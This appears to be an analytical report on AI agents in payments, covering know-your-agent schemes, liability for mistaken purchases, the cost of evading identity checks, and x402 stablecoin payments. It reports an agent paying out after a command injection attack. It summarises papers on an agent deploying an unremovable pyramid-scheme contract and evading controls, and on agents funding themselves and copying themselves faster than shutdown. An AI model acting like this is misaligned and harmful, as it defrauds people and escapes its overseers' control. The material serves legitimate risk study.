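In September, Ant International, the global payments arm of China's Ant Group, announced that it was working with Visa and Mastercard on a shared Know Your Agent (KYA) framework. Fortune's *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that they will work through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. *Know Your Agent* (2026), in the German trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin, reports that the companies want to link every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business, agree on common requirements for certifying agents, and monitor each agent's transactions continuously.

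Each network will keep its own checks and decisions. An agent that Visa has approved might get through Mastercard's process with less repeated paperwork, but Mastercard could still refuse it. So far the companies have only announced a plan to explore common principles, and no framework is in operation.

Certification is also harder for agents than for card readers, because an agent can change after it passes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate that covers one agent in one setting and states what the agent may do, how independently it may act, and under what controls. The lowest level of certificate would rest on the financial firm's own evidence, the next on tests in the firm's systems, and the highest on an independent assessor running those tests. A new model, a new tool or wider access could void the certificate.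 The paper is a working draft. Its lead author, Hsu, is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

Hsu and colleagues note that the model risk guidance US federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 leaves out generative and agentic AI. In *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (June 2026), PYMNTS concluded that the systems needed to verify an agent's identity and limits did not yet exist at scale.

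An April 2026 International Monetary Fund note, quoted by Gordon, describes a more basic mismatch between agents, which may answer the same prompt differently each time, and payment systems, which depend on "predictable rules, legal certainty, and clear accountability structures". AP2 addresses this by letting a model choose the purchase and having ordinary code check it. The code can enforce a price limit, but it can't make the model's choice predictable.

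Daly describes two pilots from November. In the first, which is live, Visa worked with BILL and Billtrust, two companies that handle business invoices. After the buyer approves an invoice, an agent starts the payment, Billtrust recognises the agent through Visa's protocol, and BILL completes the payment.

In the second, an agent belonging to the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed the balance of a euro account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. When the agent asked for a currency trade, Kinexys checked its identity and compared the request with a signed mandate. An agent at Kinexys then made the trade, referred it to a person or refused. This was a proof of concept with one agent on each side.

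In both pilots the companies already knew each other, which makes checking much easier than it would be for an airline dealing with a stranger's unfamiliar agent. Daly gives no error rates, fraud losses or payment volumes for either pilot. The figures companies quote for the growth of agent shopping usually measure something else. Visa's launch announcement cites a rise of more than 4,700% in AI-driven visits to US retail sites over a year, but this figure doesn't count payments, and the starting point was low.

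### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing?

The answer depends mainly on whether the law treats the purchase as authorised. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, and the bank must prove that a disputed use was authorised. Federal rules define unauthorised use as use by a person other than the cardholder who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit.

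This definition covers a thief who steals the agent's token and buys a ticket, but not an agent that picks a poor flight at $399, because the traveller gave it the job and gets the flight. The traveller's contract with the airline is probably binding too, since nearly every US state has a law that lets software form a contract without human review.

The $435 booking is a harder case. If nobody enforced the limit, the airline can argue that it never heard of one and that the agent appeared to have the traveller's authority. The rules also refer to use by "a person", and a court might treat the agent as the traveller's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's shopping assistant when it applied the hacking law. The court might then decide that the traveller had made the purchase, though by mistake, and the $50 cap would not limit the traveller's liability.

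Debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which could be harsher on consumers. Under the official commentary on its rules, a consumer who lets someone else, such as a relative or co-worker, make transfers is fully liable for any that exceed the authority given, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. If this applied to agents, a traveller who paid by debit card would bear the whole $435.

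A signed mandate could help or hurt the traveller in these disputes. If the mandate sets a $400 limit, the bank and the airline would struggle to show that a $435 charge was authorised. But if the agent books a $380 ticket for a stranger, the same mandate would make the charge harder for the traveller to dispute.

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive normally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank did not require strong authentication, meaning two independent proofs such as a phone and a fingerprint, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

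EU law also requires the authentication for an online payment to be linked to a specific amount and payee. AP2's mode for a customer who is present fits this rule well, but the overnight mode fits badly because the traveller has approved only a ceiling and the final price does not exist yet. The nearest existing arrangement is a merchant-initiated payment, such as a subscription, in which a customer authenticates once and agrees to later charges. Customers can usually reclaim such a charge within eight weeks if they had not agreed an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. A traveller who had signed a €400 limit would struggle to argue that a €399 fare was more than they expected. EU shoppers also have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but that right does not cover flights.

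After refunding a customer, the bank can often take the money back from the merchant under the card networks' rules, a process called a chargeback. The merchant usually bears the loss from online fraud, but the bank usually does if it confirmed the customer's identity through 3-D Secure, the system that sends shoppers to their banking app for approval. The agent's operator has no fixed role in this process, though the traveller might have a claim under the operator's terms, and a network could remove the agent from its registry.

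Visa and Mastercard write the rules on who bears losses, and banks and merchants have to accept them to take part. That gives the networks more power than a standards body has. An airline can ignore a new signature standard with little consequence, but it would take notice if a network made it bear the losses from unregistered agents. AP2 leaves decisions about liability to others. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes mandates as evidence that could help networks decide who is liable, but the specification does not cover how to use that evidence in a dispute.

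Where the networks place the loss would also affect which agents get through. Suppose a party earns *m* on each good payment of value *V*, and bears the full loss when a payment is fraudulent. If *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, it breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × *m* = *p* × (*V* − *m*), which gives *p* = *m* / *V*.

If the airline earns $20 on a $400 ticket, it can accept an agent as long as fewer than 5% of that agent's bookings are fraudulent. If the issuing bank earns $8 in fees on the same ticket and the loss falls on the bank, its threshold is 2%. Moving the loss to the bank would encourage the airline to accept registered agents, but it would also give the bank reason to decline some agents that the airline would have accepted at its own risk.

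## How much does a know-your-customer check establish, and what does it cost to get round?

The card companies' plans for "know your agent" would link each agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business, so they depend on the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks already make. An airline selling a ticket to a traveller's agent, for example, would not check the traveller itself but would rely on the check that the traveller's bank made, perhaps years before the traveller had an agent.

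### What the rules require

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international anti-money-laundering standards, which countries then write into law. Its Recommendation 10 requires financial firms to identify customers using "reliable documents, data or information from independent sources", according to FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*. The standards also cover cryptocurrency businesses and some firms outside finance, but not ordinary shops or web forums.

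The US regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) requires a bank to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account. The bank then has a "reasonable time" after opening to verify these details, so a customer may be using the account before the bank has finished. It can check documents, compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database, or do both. It must also have procedures for customers who never appear in person or who have no photo ID.

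The law requires a bank's procedures to let it form a "reasonable belief", not certainty, that it knows the customer's true identity. The neighbouring section of the code on eCFR also requires the bank to monitor accounts for suspicious transactions and keep information on the beneficial owners of companies, meaning the people who ultimately own or control them.

The European Banking Authority (2022) set common standards for checking new customers remotely under the EU's current anti-money-laundering directive. Regulation 2024/1624 will apply directly in every member state from July 2027, according to In Principle's *Remote onboarding of new customers*. AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, has published draft standards under which firms would adjust their checks to the risk each customer presents.

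### Opening an account by phone

Suppose the traveller opens a bank account from home. A typical check goes like this:

1. The traveller types in a name, date of birth, address and identification number.
2. The traveller photographs a driving licence. Software reads it and looks for signs that someone has altered it or made it from scratch. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) adds a test of "document liveness": whether the original physical document is present.
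3. The traveller takes a selfie, and software compares the face with the photo on the licence.
4. A liveness check looks for signs that the selfie comes from a person in front of the camera. An active check has the traveller do something, such as turn their head. A passive check needs nothing beyond the picture.
5. The bank compares the details with outside records and looks for the name on government lists of terrorists.
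6. An employee may review anything doubtful. Once the account is open, the bank watches the transactions.

A company would also have to send registration papers and name its owners.

Some passports and identity cards contain a chip that can prove cryptographically that the data on it is genuine. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, reports that chips resist visual forgery but need special equipment to read and don't suit many remote checks. Most remote checks therefore depend on pictures.

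### What a pass shows

If every step works, the bank knows that the identity is real and that its owner was in front of the camera once. It doesn't know what that person intends, whether they are acting for somebody else, or who will use the account the next day. After that, the bank mostly recognises the customer by a password or a phone, and the customer can hand either to an agent, a relative or a criminal. The US banks that found outside agents in customers' accounts had presumably checked those customers, but the checks didn't help them tell an authorised agent from a rogue one.

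A correct name is still useful because the bank knows whom to bill if the traveller's agent runs up a debt. If the agent is hostile, the name may belong to a victim or to someone who sold an account for cash. A 2025 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, quoted by CFOtech Asia, found that accounts used in organised fraud are commonly registered to "fake, stolen, or borrowed identities".

### Forged identities

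AI has made forged documents much cheaper. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, a website that sold fake images of passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026, after the site had produced more than 10,000 images, according to the Justice Department's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. Customers could choose an image that looked like a scan or like a photograph of the document on a table, and many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges accept either.

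Whether a generated image of an identity document passes a check depends on what the check examines. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) found that open-source image models could copy a document's layout, colours and general design but not its materials and fine texture. It concluded that the models, used without modification, pose a limited threat to checks that examine materials and texture, but warned that many checks may not examine them.

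Das and colleagues tested how well publicly available AI models could detect synthetic ID cards they had not seen before. Even the strongest models accepted more than 25% of the fakes at settings chosen for security. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products, which ought to do better. Its trials ran from July 2025 to January 2026, according to Microblink, a vendor that took part. The department set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each kind of check.

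| Check | Systems tested | Systems that met the minimum for security | Best system's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the document genuine? | 7 | 2 | Accepted 0.88% of fakes, refused 3.15% of genuine documents |
| Does the selfie match the document? | 16 | 10 (these met every minimum) | Matched the wrong person less than 0.01% of the time, missed under 0.08% of true matches |
| Is the face live? (active) | 6 | 3 | Accepted no fakes, refused 6% of real people |
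| Is the face live? (passive) | 12 | 1 | Accepted 1.7% of fakes, refused under 0.5% of real people |

Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that document checks were the weak point. One system refused more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of the fakes. The system that refused the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.79% of the forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. A bank that picks a product because customers rarely complain about it could end up with that system.

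Face matching did better. The Department of Homeland Security tested it with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. But the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, and only seven of the 16 systems kept errors of this kind acceptably low, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Real impostors probably resemble their victims more than a randomly chosen volunteer does.

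The liveness results in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* concern presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake. Das and colleagues distinguish these from injection attacks, in which manipulated images enter the system without passing through the camera. A good score against presentation attacks is little evidence that a system can stop injection attacks.

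### Stolen identities

A thief who uses a real person's details can pass the database step, because the details are correct. *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), from the UK fraud prevention service Cifas, reports more than 242,000 cases of identity fraud in 2025, or 54% of all the cases in its national database. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports nearly 130,000 cases in the first half of 2026, up 9% on a year earlier. Cifas members can only record the fraud they notice, and Cifas attributes some of the general rise in 2025 to better reporting.

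Someone using a stolen identity still has to pass the facial check. FATF describes a scheme in one country in which criminals merged details of victims and suspects into "hybrid" identities, which they used to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. AI helps with this step too. FATF says that anyone with a smartphone can now make a convincing deepfake within minutes, though the best systems in the US trials stopped nearly all the fakes used to test them.

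An impostor does not always have to pass the check in person. According to the Justice Department, North Korean IT workers earned hundreds of thousands of dollars from jobs, and much of that income was reported to US authorities under the stolen identities of real Americans. The employers had a real person's name on file, but someone else was doing the work. A bank is in the same position when someone other than the verified customer uses an account.

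### Borrowed and rented accounts

A person who sells their own account has a genuine document, a live face and a matching entry in every database, so even a perfect checker would correctly pass them. AI changes little about this. It may make it cheaper to write to people who might lend their identities, but a criminal still has to find, persuade and usually pay a person for each one.

People willing to sell or lend their bank accounts don't seem very hard to find. In November 2026 police in Indore, India, arrested five men for allegedly selling their accounts to fraudsters, according to Rediff's *Indore Police Busts Gang Selling Bank Accounts For Cyber Fraud* (2026). Some had allegedly opened the accounts to sell them. In Ireland, more than €7 million passed through money mule accounts in a year, and almost half of young adults have been approached by someone who wanted to use their account,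 according to The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026).

Money mules are people whose accounts carry stolen money. Cifas recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, up 69% on a year earlier, and 57% involved people under 30. Some of that increase may come from how members file cases, because Cifas only recently gave mules a separate category. The wider category, misuse of an account by its genuine holder, came to 106,000 cases in 2025, nearly a quarter of the database. Even a perfect identity check would not have rejected these customers as impostors, because they were who they claimed to be.

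Some people who lend their accounts do not know they are helping to launder money. Reddick (2026), in *Leader of vast money mule operation that laundered cybercriminal proceeds pleads guilty*, describes a network that recruited more than 15,000 people through websites for fake companies. Applicants took an employment test, signed a contract, and believed their job was to pass on payments for their employer. The network ran from 2007 to 2014, long before generative AI.

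### Front companies

An account held in a company's name can hide from the bank who controls it. Resistant AI, a firm that sells fraud detection, bought a verified business account from a seller on the messaging service Telegram to see whether such offers were real. The documents were fake and the company was missing from the business registry, but the account worked, according to FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025). One purchase can't show how common this is, but in this case somebody had approved a business customer that a registry search would have exposed.

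A registry search wouldn't help against a company that exists but does no business and whose director lent their name for a fee. The duty to record beneficial owners only works if the company names them truthfully. A front company could also undermine know-your-agent schemes that rely on verified businesses, because it could register as an agent's operator and its signature would be valid.

### What an identity costs

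The cheapest check to get round is the code that most platforms text to a new user's phone. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge to receive these codes for fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the average price was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. If they are right, checking the identity of people who buy SIM cards makes fake accounts more expensive even on platforms that don't check identity themselves.

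The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index covers services including online banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, according to its *Methodology*. The price for each service buys only the phone code. An account that has passed a full identity check costs far more. The best figures come from AMLTRIX, an anti-money-laundering group that examined 25 dark-web markets and forums. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap ‘full identity packs’ undermine biometric security* reports AMLTRIX's findings on pre-verified accounts and on identity packs, which contain a document scan, a matching selfie and personal data. The Independent's *People’s identities are being sold on the dark web for just £30* adds a price for business accounts from the same research, and Free Press Journal's *Cyber Fraud* gives prices from police in Indore.

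| What the buyer gets | Asking price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Phone code for a new US account | $0.26 | University of Cambridge |
| Picture of a forged document | About $15 | Das and colleagues |
| Identity pack for a US person | $45–100 | Biometric Update |
| Savings account in another person's name, India | 15,000–20,000 rupees (roughly $200) | Free Press Journal |
| Verified cryptocurrency account | $200–400 | Biometric Update |
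| Verified UK business account | Up to £2,000 | The Independent |

These are asking prices, and some sellers deliver nothing. AMLTRIX thinks listings for Irish and UK passports at over $2,500 are often scams aimed at other criminals.

AMLTRIX treats the gap between a $30 pack and a $300 account as the price of getting past the live face check. The gap also covers the seller's labour and profit, but it allows a rough estimate of how often a bought pack works. If a criminal buys packs at price *b* and gets an account from a share *r* of them, each account costs *b* / *r*. At $30 a pack, buying a finished account for $300 is cheaper only if fewer than one attempt in ten succeeds. At $72, the middle of the US range, the break-even point is about one in four. So if buyers of finished accounts are choosing the cheaper option, most attempts to pass a check with a bought pack probably fail.

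A better detector raises the expected cost of getting a forged document accepted. At $15 per forgery, a forger would spend about $109 for each document accepted by the system that let through 13.79% of fakes, and about $1,700 with the best system, which let through 0.88%. These figures only indicate scale, because the trial used different forgeries from the $15 ones, and a bank that blocks repeated attempts would raise both figures.

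A forger who faces a $1,700 bill will look for another way to get an account, though. If somebody nearby will sell a real one for $200, an account at that bank costs $200, however good its document checker is. Better detection and cheaper AI forgery both matter less once using someone else's account is the cheapest route. The remaining limit is the supply of people willing to hand over their accounts, and a criminal who needs ten thousand of them will have to pay more, or work harder, than one who needs three.

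### When evasion pays

Buying an identity makes sense when the expected gain from the account, before the service closes it, is larger than the cost. If an account earns *w* a day, and the service has a chance *h* of closing it on any given day, the account lasts 1 / *h* days on average. With *c* as the cost of the identity, evasion pays if

*w* / *h* > *c*.

The identity check raises the cost of an account (*c*), while monitoring after sign-up raises the daily chance that the account is closed (*h*). If a verified account costs $300, earns $100 a day and has a 10% daily chance of closure, it brings in $1,000 on average, which is more than it cost. If monitoring raises the daily chance to 50%, the average falls to $200 and the buyer loses money.

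FATF lists signs that investigators look for, such as money that leaves an account as soon as it arrives, one device serving several supposedly unrelated customers, and a network address that doesn't fit the customer's profile. Legitimate agents that run on cloud servers may also show the last sign.

The table shows the rule applied to three kinds of abuse at three prices. The phone code is there for comparison, on the assumption that it is the only check a service makes.

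| Use of the account | Expected gain per account | Phone code, $0.26 | Verified account, $300 | Verified account at ten times the price, $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting 100 paid comments | $5 | Pays | Loses | Loses |
| Moving stolen money | About $670 | Pays | Pays | Loses |
| A 1% chance of a $25 million transfer | $250,000 | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The first row uses a University of Cambridge figure of about $10 for 200 fake comments, or five cents each. The number of comments before closure is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. An account that costs $0.26 pays for itself with its sixth comment, while one that costs $300 needs 6,000. Somebody who wanted 10,000 such accounts would pay $2,600 for phone codes or $3 million for verified identities, and would earn $50,000 either way.

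The second row divides the $10 million or more that Reddick's network laundered by its 15,000 mules. The result overstates the gain per mule, because the network paid a cut to the people who collected the cash. It is also an average, and some mules presumably moved far more than others. At $300, this kind of crime still leaves some profit, so a moderate rise in price or earlier account closure could make a real difference.

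The last row is based on a case in FATF's report. Criminals used deepfakes to stage a video conference with supposed senior executives, and a company's finance chief sent $25 million to a fraudulent account. The authorities froze part of the money. Even if only one in a hundred such attempts succeeded and each required a new $3,000 account, the criminals would have spent $300,000 on accounts to gain $25 million.

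If the airline required a verified account for every booking, a fraudster who buys $400 tickets on stolen cards and resells them at half price would have to sell two before the airline closed the account to recover its $300 cost. The requirement would make it unprofitable to use a new account for each ticket, but it wouldn't stop someone who needs a single seat under a false name and is willing to pay for it.

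Reusing an identity can lower the price of getting round a check, and using a capable agent can raise the gain. AMLTRIX found that criminals can open accounts at several firms with the same identity, so an identity that works at five of them costs a fifth as much per account. A firm can refuse to accept the same identity twice, but it can't see what its competitors have accepted unless they share records. An agent that holds a convincing conversation can earn more from each account and may take longer to catch, which raises *w* and lowers *h*. Someone who wouldn't pay $300 for an identity to run a simple spam script might therefore pay it to run a capable agent.

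## What control remains when an agent pays in cryptocurrency?

The checks on cards and bank accounts all rely on a company that keeps a record of the customer, even if the name on it is wrong. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need such a company. Its balance is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers copy and update together.

To create a wallet, software picks a very large random number, the private key, and computes from it a public key and an address, which works like an account number. A payment is a short message, such as "send 20 tokens from this address to that one", signed with the private key. The computers that maintain the ledger check that the signature matches the address and that the balance covers the payment. They don't check who signed, so whoever has the key controls the money, whether that is the traveller, a thief or a program. An agent can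 create ten thousand wallets at no cost, each in well under a second.

Many people instead leave their keys with a company, such as an exchange, that makes payments on their instructions. This is a custodial wallet, and the company can refuse a payment as a bank can.

Agents mostly pay with stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar for each token, holds reserves and promises to buy the token back at the same price. Agents use stablecoins partly to avoid card fees. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard US online card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a seller would pay about 30 cents in fees on a one-cent sale.

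### A one-cent purchase with x402

x402 is a scheme for paying by stablecoin inside an ordinary web request. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Cloudflare developed it, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software, now runs it, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

Suppose the traveller's agent wants past fares between Chicago and Denver from a data seller that charges one cent. Cloudflare's *x402* describes the exchange:

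1. The agent asks the seller's server for the data.
2. The server answers with the code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price, the token, the blockchain and the seller's address.
3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The seller usually passes the payment to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits it to the blockchain.
5. The seller returns the data with a confirmation.

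According to Fireblocks, which sells wallet software, the signed payment contains the payer's and payee's addresses, the amount, a start and end time, and a one-time number. The facilitator pays the blockchain's transaction fee but can't take more than the signed amount or send the money elsewhere. The x402 Foundation requires this of every payment method in the scheme.

The payment has no field for the traveller's name, the $400 limit or the reason for the purchase. x402's documentation treats the wallet address as the buyer's identity, and a buyer can use a new address for each purchase. AP2 mandates can accompany stablecoin payments, but x402 doesn't require them.

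The traveller can still decide how much money to put in the wallet. An agent with only $400 can't make a $435 payment, even if it follows instructions on a malicious web page. But if the agent makes a bad purchase at $399, the traveller can't ask a bank for a chargeback. x402's documentation describes its standard payment as irreversible, so a refund depends on the seller's goodwill.

### How much of the trade is real?

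Visa counts 109.6 million x402 payments since May 2025, worth about $15.0 million after adjustments. Other counts give larger totals, but most of the payments they include are not purchases by agents.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) examines 280 days of x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, and finds that 85% were between addresses that appeared linked. In one case, a single source gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which sent 98% of what it received back to the source. The paper doesn't call all such payments fake, because a company that holds wallets for its customers could produce a similar pattern. But payment counts are cheap to inflate. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in transaction fees, which the facilitators pay.

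*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) used data for three blockchains from TRM Labs, a blockchain-tracing company. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers cut the total by about half. Hodge then applied a loose and a strict test of whether the payer was an agent. Both excluded wallets that kept paying the same price, which looked more like simple scripts, but Hodge acknowledges that this may leave out agents that buy only one thing.

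Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a far higher value because it includes every payment that uses x402's signing method. About 88% of the money passed through one contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains. x402 payments are hard to count separately because, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, they look identical on the blockchain to other signed transfers of the same type. Ling and colleagues and Hodge avoided most of the problem by counting only payments submitted by known x402 facilitators.

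| Count | Scope | Payments | Value | What remains after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Between $188,000 and $20.3 million of independent trade |
| Hodge | Three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which agents account for 0.6% to 7.5% |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | About 2.2 million agent payments |

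Hodge's range works out to roughly $10,000 to $120,000 a month in agent spending. Bitquery's 2.2 million payments would be worth about $22,000 at one cent each, though many were for less. So agents probably spend tens of thousands of dollars a month through x402, which is a tiny market.

There isn't much to buy either. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings on Base in the main x402 catalogue, but they led to only 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10. The identifiable sellers in Hodge's data mostly offered AI services, data, financial services and speculative tokens.

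### What an issuer can freeze

Unlike Bitcoin, a stablecoin has an issuer, which writes the program that moves the tokens. The programs behind large stablecoins include a list of blocked addresses, and a payment from a blocked address fails even with a valid signature. In Hodge's data, 99.6% of x402 value was in the stablecoin USDC, so its issuer, Circle, could stop nearly any of today's x402 payments if it knew which address to block.

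The US stablecoin law of 2025, the GENIUS Act, will require issuers to be able to "block, freeze, and reject specific or impermissible transactions", according to the text quoted in Steptoe's *The GENIUS Act and Financial Crimes Compliance*. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC, which regulates national banks, finished its rule in October. The rule covers matters such as reserves and redemption but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking.

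In April 2026, two Treasury offices, FinCEN (financial crime) and OFAC (sanctions), proposed rules that would treat stablecoin issuers as financial institutions. Issuers would have to be able to carry out court orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). They could choose the technical method themselves, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

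These duties differ for customers and strangers. An issuer would have to check customers who buy tokens directly from it. Suppose one of them sends tokens to an agent's wallet, and the agent pays a data seller. The issuer wouldn't have to find out who controls the agent's wallet, monitor the payment or report it as suspicious, according to the law firm Sidley. It would still have to be able to block the payment, and sanctions law would apply even if the issuer had never dealt with either wallet, according to Crystal Intelligence, which sells compliance tools.

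Freezing therefore depends on somebody else identifying the wallet first. An agent can move its tokens in seconds, long before a court can order a freeze. It can also spread $10,000 evenly across 100 wallets, so that freezing one costs it only $100, or exchange its stablecoins for bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze.

Since June 2024, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has required issuers of stablecoins tied to one currency to be licensed banks or electronic-money institutions and to redeem tokens at face value. EU sanctions law requires firms to freeze the assets of people on its lists.

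### Exchanges, wallet companies and merchants

An agent usually needs an exchange to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. US exchanges generally count as money transmitters, which must register with FinCEN, run anti-money-laundering programmes and pass on the sender's details with transfers of $3,000 or more. A wider bill on crypto markets was still pending after a Senate vote in September, according to EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer Regime* (2026).

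EU exchanges need a licence under MiCA and must attach the sender's and recipient's details to transfers of any size. If a customer sends more than €1,000 to a wallet outside the exchange, the exchange must assess whether the customer controls that wallet. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will ban anonymous accounts at exchanges from July 2027. An exchange's identity check has the same weaknesses as a bank's.

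The same rules broadly apply to companies that hold customers' keys. They don't apply in the same way to a company that only supplies wallet software, because it never has the key and can't stop a payment. An agent that generates its own key needs neither kind of company.

Facilitators could also refuse particular wallets. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator handled 64% of the x402 payments on Base, so its refusal would matter. But a seller can submit payments to the blockchain without a facilitator, and it is unclear how far existing rules for payment firms cover a facilitator that never holds the money.

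Merchants have the most freedom in deciding what to check. US and EU law does not generally require someone selling past fare data for a cent to know who the buyer is, though the seller can still ask for a signed request, an account or a mandate along with the payment. US security rules require airlines to collect a passenger's full name and date of birth however the passenger pays.

### What blockchain tracing shows

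Anyone can see the amount, time and addresses of every payment on most blockchains, while a bank's records are much harder for outsiders to get. Investigators can group wallets that were first funded from the same source, which is how Ling and colleagues discovered that thousands of apparently separate buyers belonged to a few operations. If the payments lead to an exchange, the exchange may have the customer's name on file.

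When no exchange is involved, tracing may identify a group of wallets but not their owner. Bitquery found that twenty wallets submitted nine in ten x402-type payments on Base and that one wallet had funded all twenty in identical instalments, but it couldn't work out who ran them. Transaction records can also be misleading. Scammers had sent counterfeit tokens to those wallets from addresses that resembled real ones, so most of the wallets' apparent funders were fake.

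An investigator also can't tell from a payment whether an agent, a script or a person made it. People can declare in registries that they own an agent's wallet, but Hodge reports that most participants don't use them. Hodge adds that x402 payments fall below nearly every value that would trigger a review but exceed nearly every limit on the number of payments, so monitoring designed for human spending fits them badly.

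Mixers make tracing even harder by pooling many people's coins and paying them out again, so outsiders can't easily match deposits to withdrawals.

### Does cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm?

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts...* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that it does, and bases much of its case on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically under set conditions. In most cases, nobody can change or delete a smart contract once it is on the blockchain.

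Their main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. The agent creates a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Marino and Juels use it to describe three kinds of harm:

- **Autonomy.** Nobody can remove the contract, so it may go on collecting victims' money after someone has switched the agent off.
- **Anonymity.** Investigators may be unable to trace the contract to the agent, or even to learn that an agent wrote it.
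- **Automaticity.** The agent can offer a reward through another contract, and strangers will work for it because payment doesn't depend on trusting the agent. They may not know that they are working for one.

Reported accidents include one in which the agent Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 in tokens but sent $450,000 worth. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency after a command injection attack.

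Marino and Juels respond to the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes, now committed by agents, by arguing that agents can work at greater scale, make mistakes of their own, and seek money as a step towards some other goal. They seem right about scale, but the three harms are not equally new. Fraudsters already use contracts that nobody can remove. Automaticity is the more distinctive problem, because a system with no reputation and no legal existence could hire people. This is limited in practice because the contract must be able to verify that the work is done, which is easy for a token transfer and hard for most things that happen in the physical world.

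Marino and Juels acknowledge that blockchains are more controllable than their theory suggests, since issuers can freeze tokens and exchanges can identify customers. But they argue that an agent may learn to avoid these controls by using issuers or exchanges with lax checks. Stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them, which supports their argument.

They propose spending limits, wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's, and off switches in contracts. A developer can build these into an agent's wallet, but they won't restrain an agent that creates its own. For that reason, they want developers to test every agent before release for the ability to learn to use cryptocurrency, including agents not meant to have a wallet.

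### An agent that pays its own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that earns enough to keep itself running without a human sponsor. It describes four levels of independence. At the first, an agent uses tools but depends on a person's accounts and money. At the second, it holds its own funds and covers its costs. At the third, it can copy itself to new machines faster than others shut the copies down. At the fourth, it can also revise its own methods when services change their defences.

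An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue, E[*R*], is at least its operating cost, *C*:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*.

An agent's costs include running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, and an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. After the model's cost, that would leave $32 for everything else. Selling through x402 looks much less promising, because the median seller on Base earned $2.50 in August, according to Bitquery, while a month of that model would cost $744.

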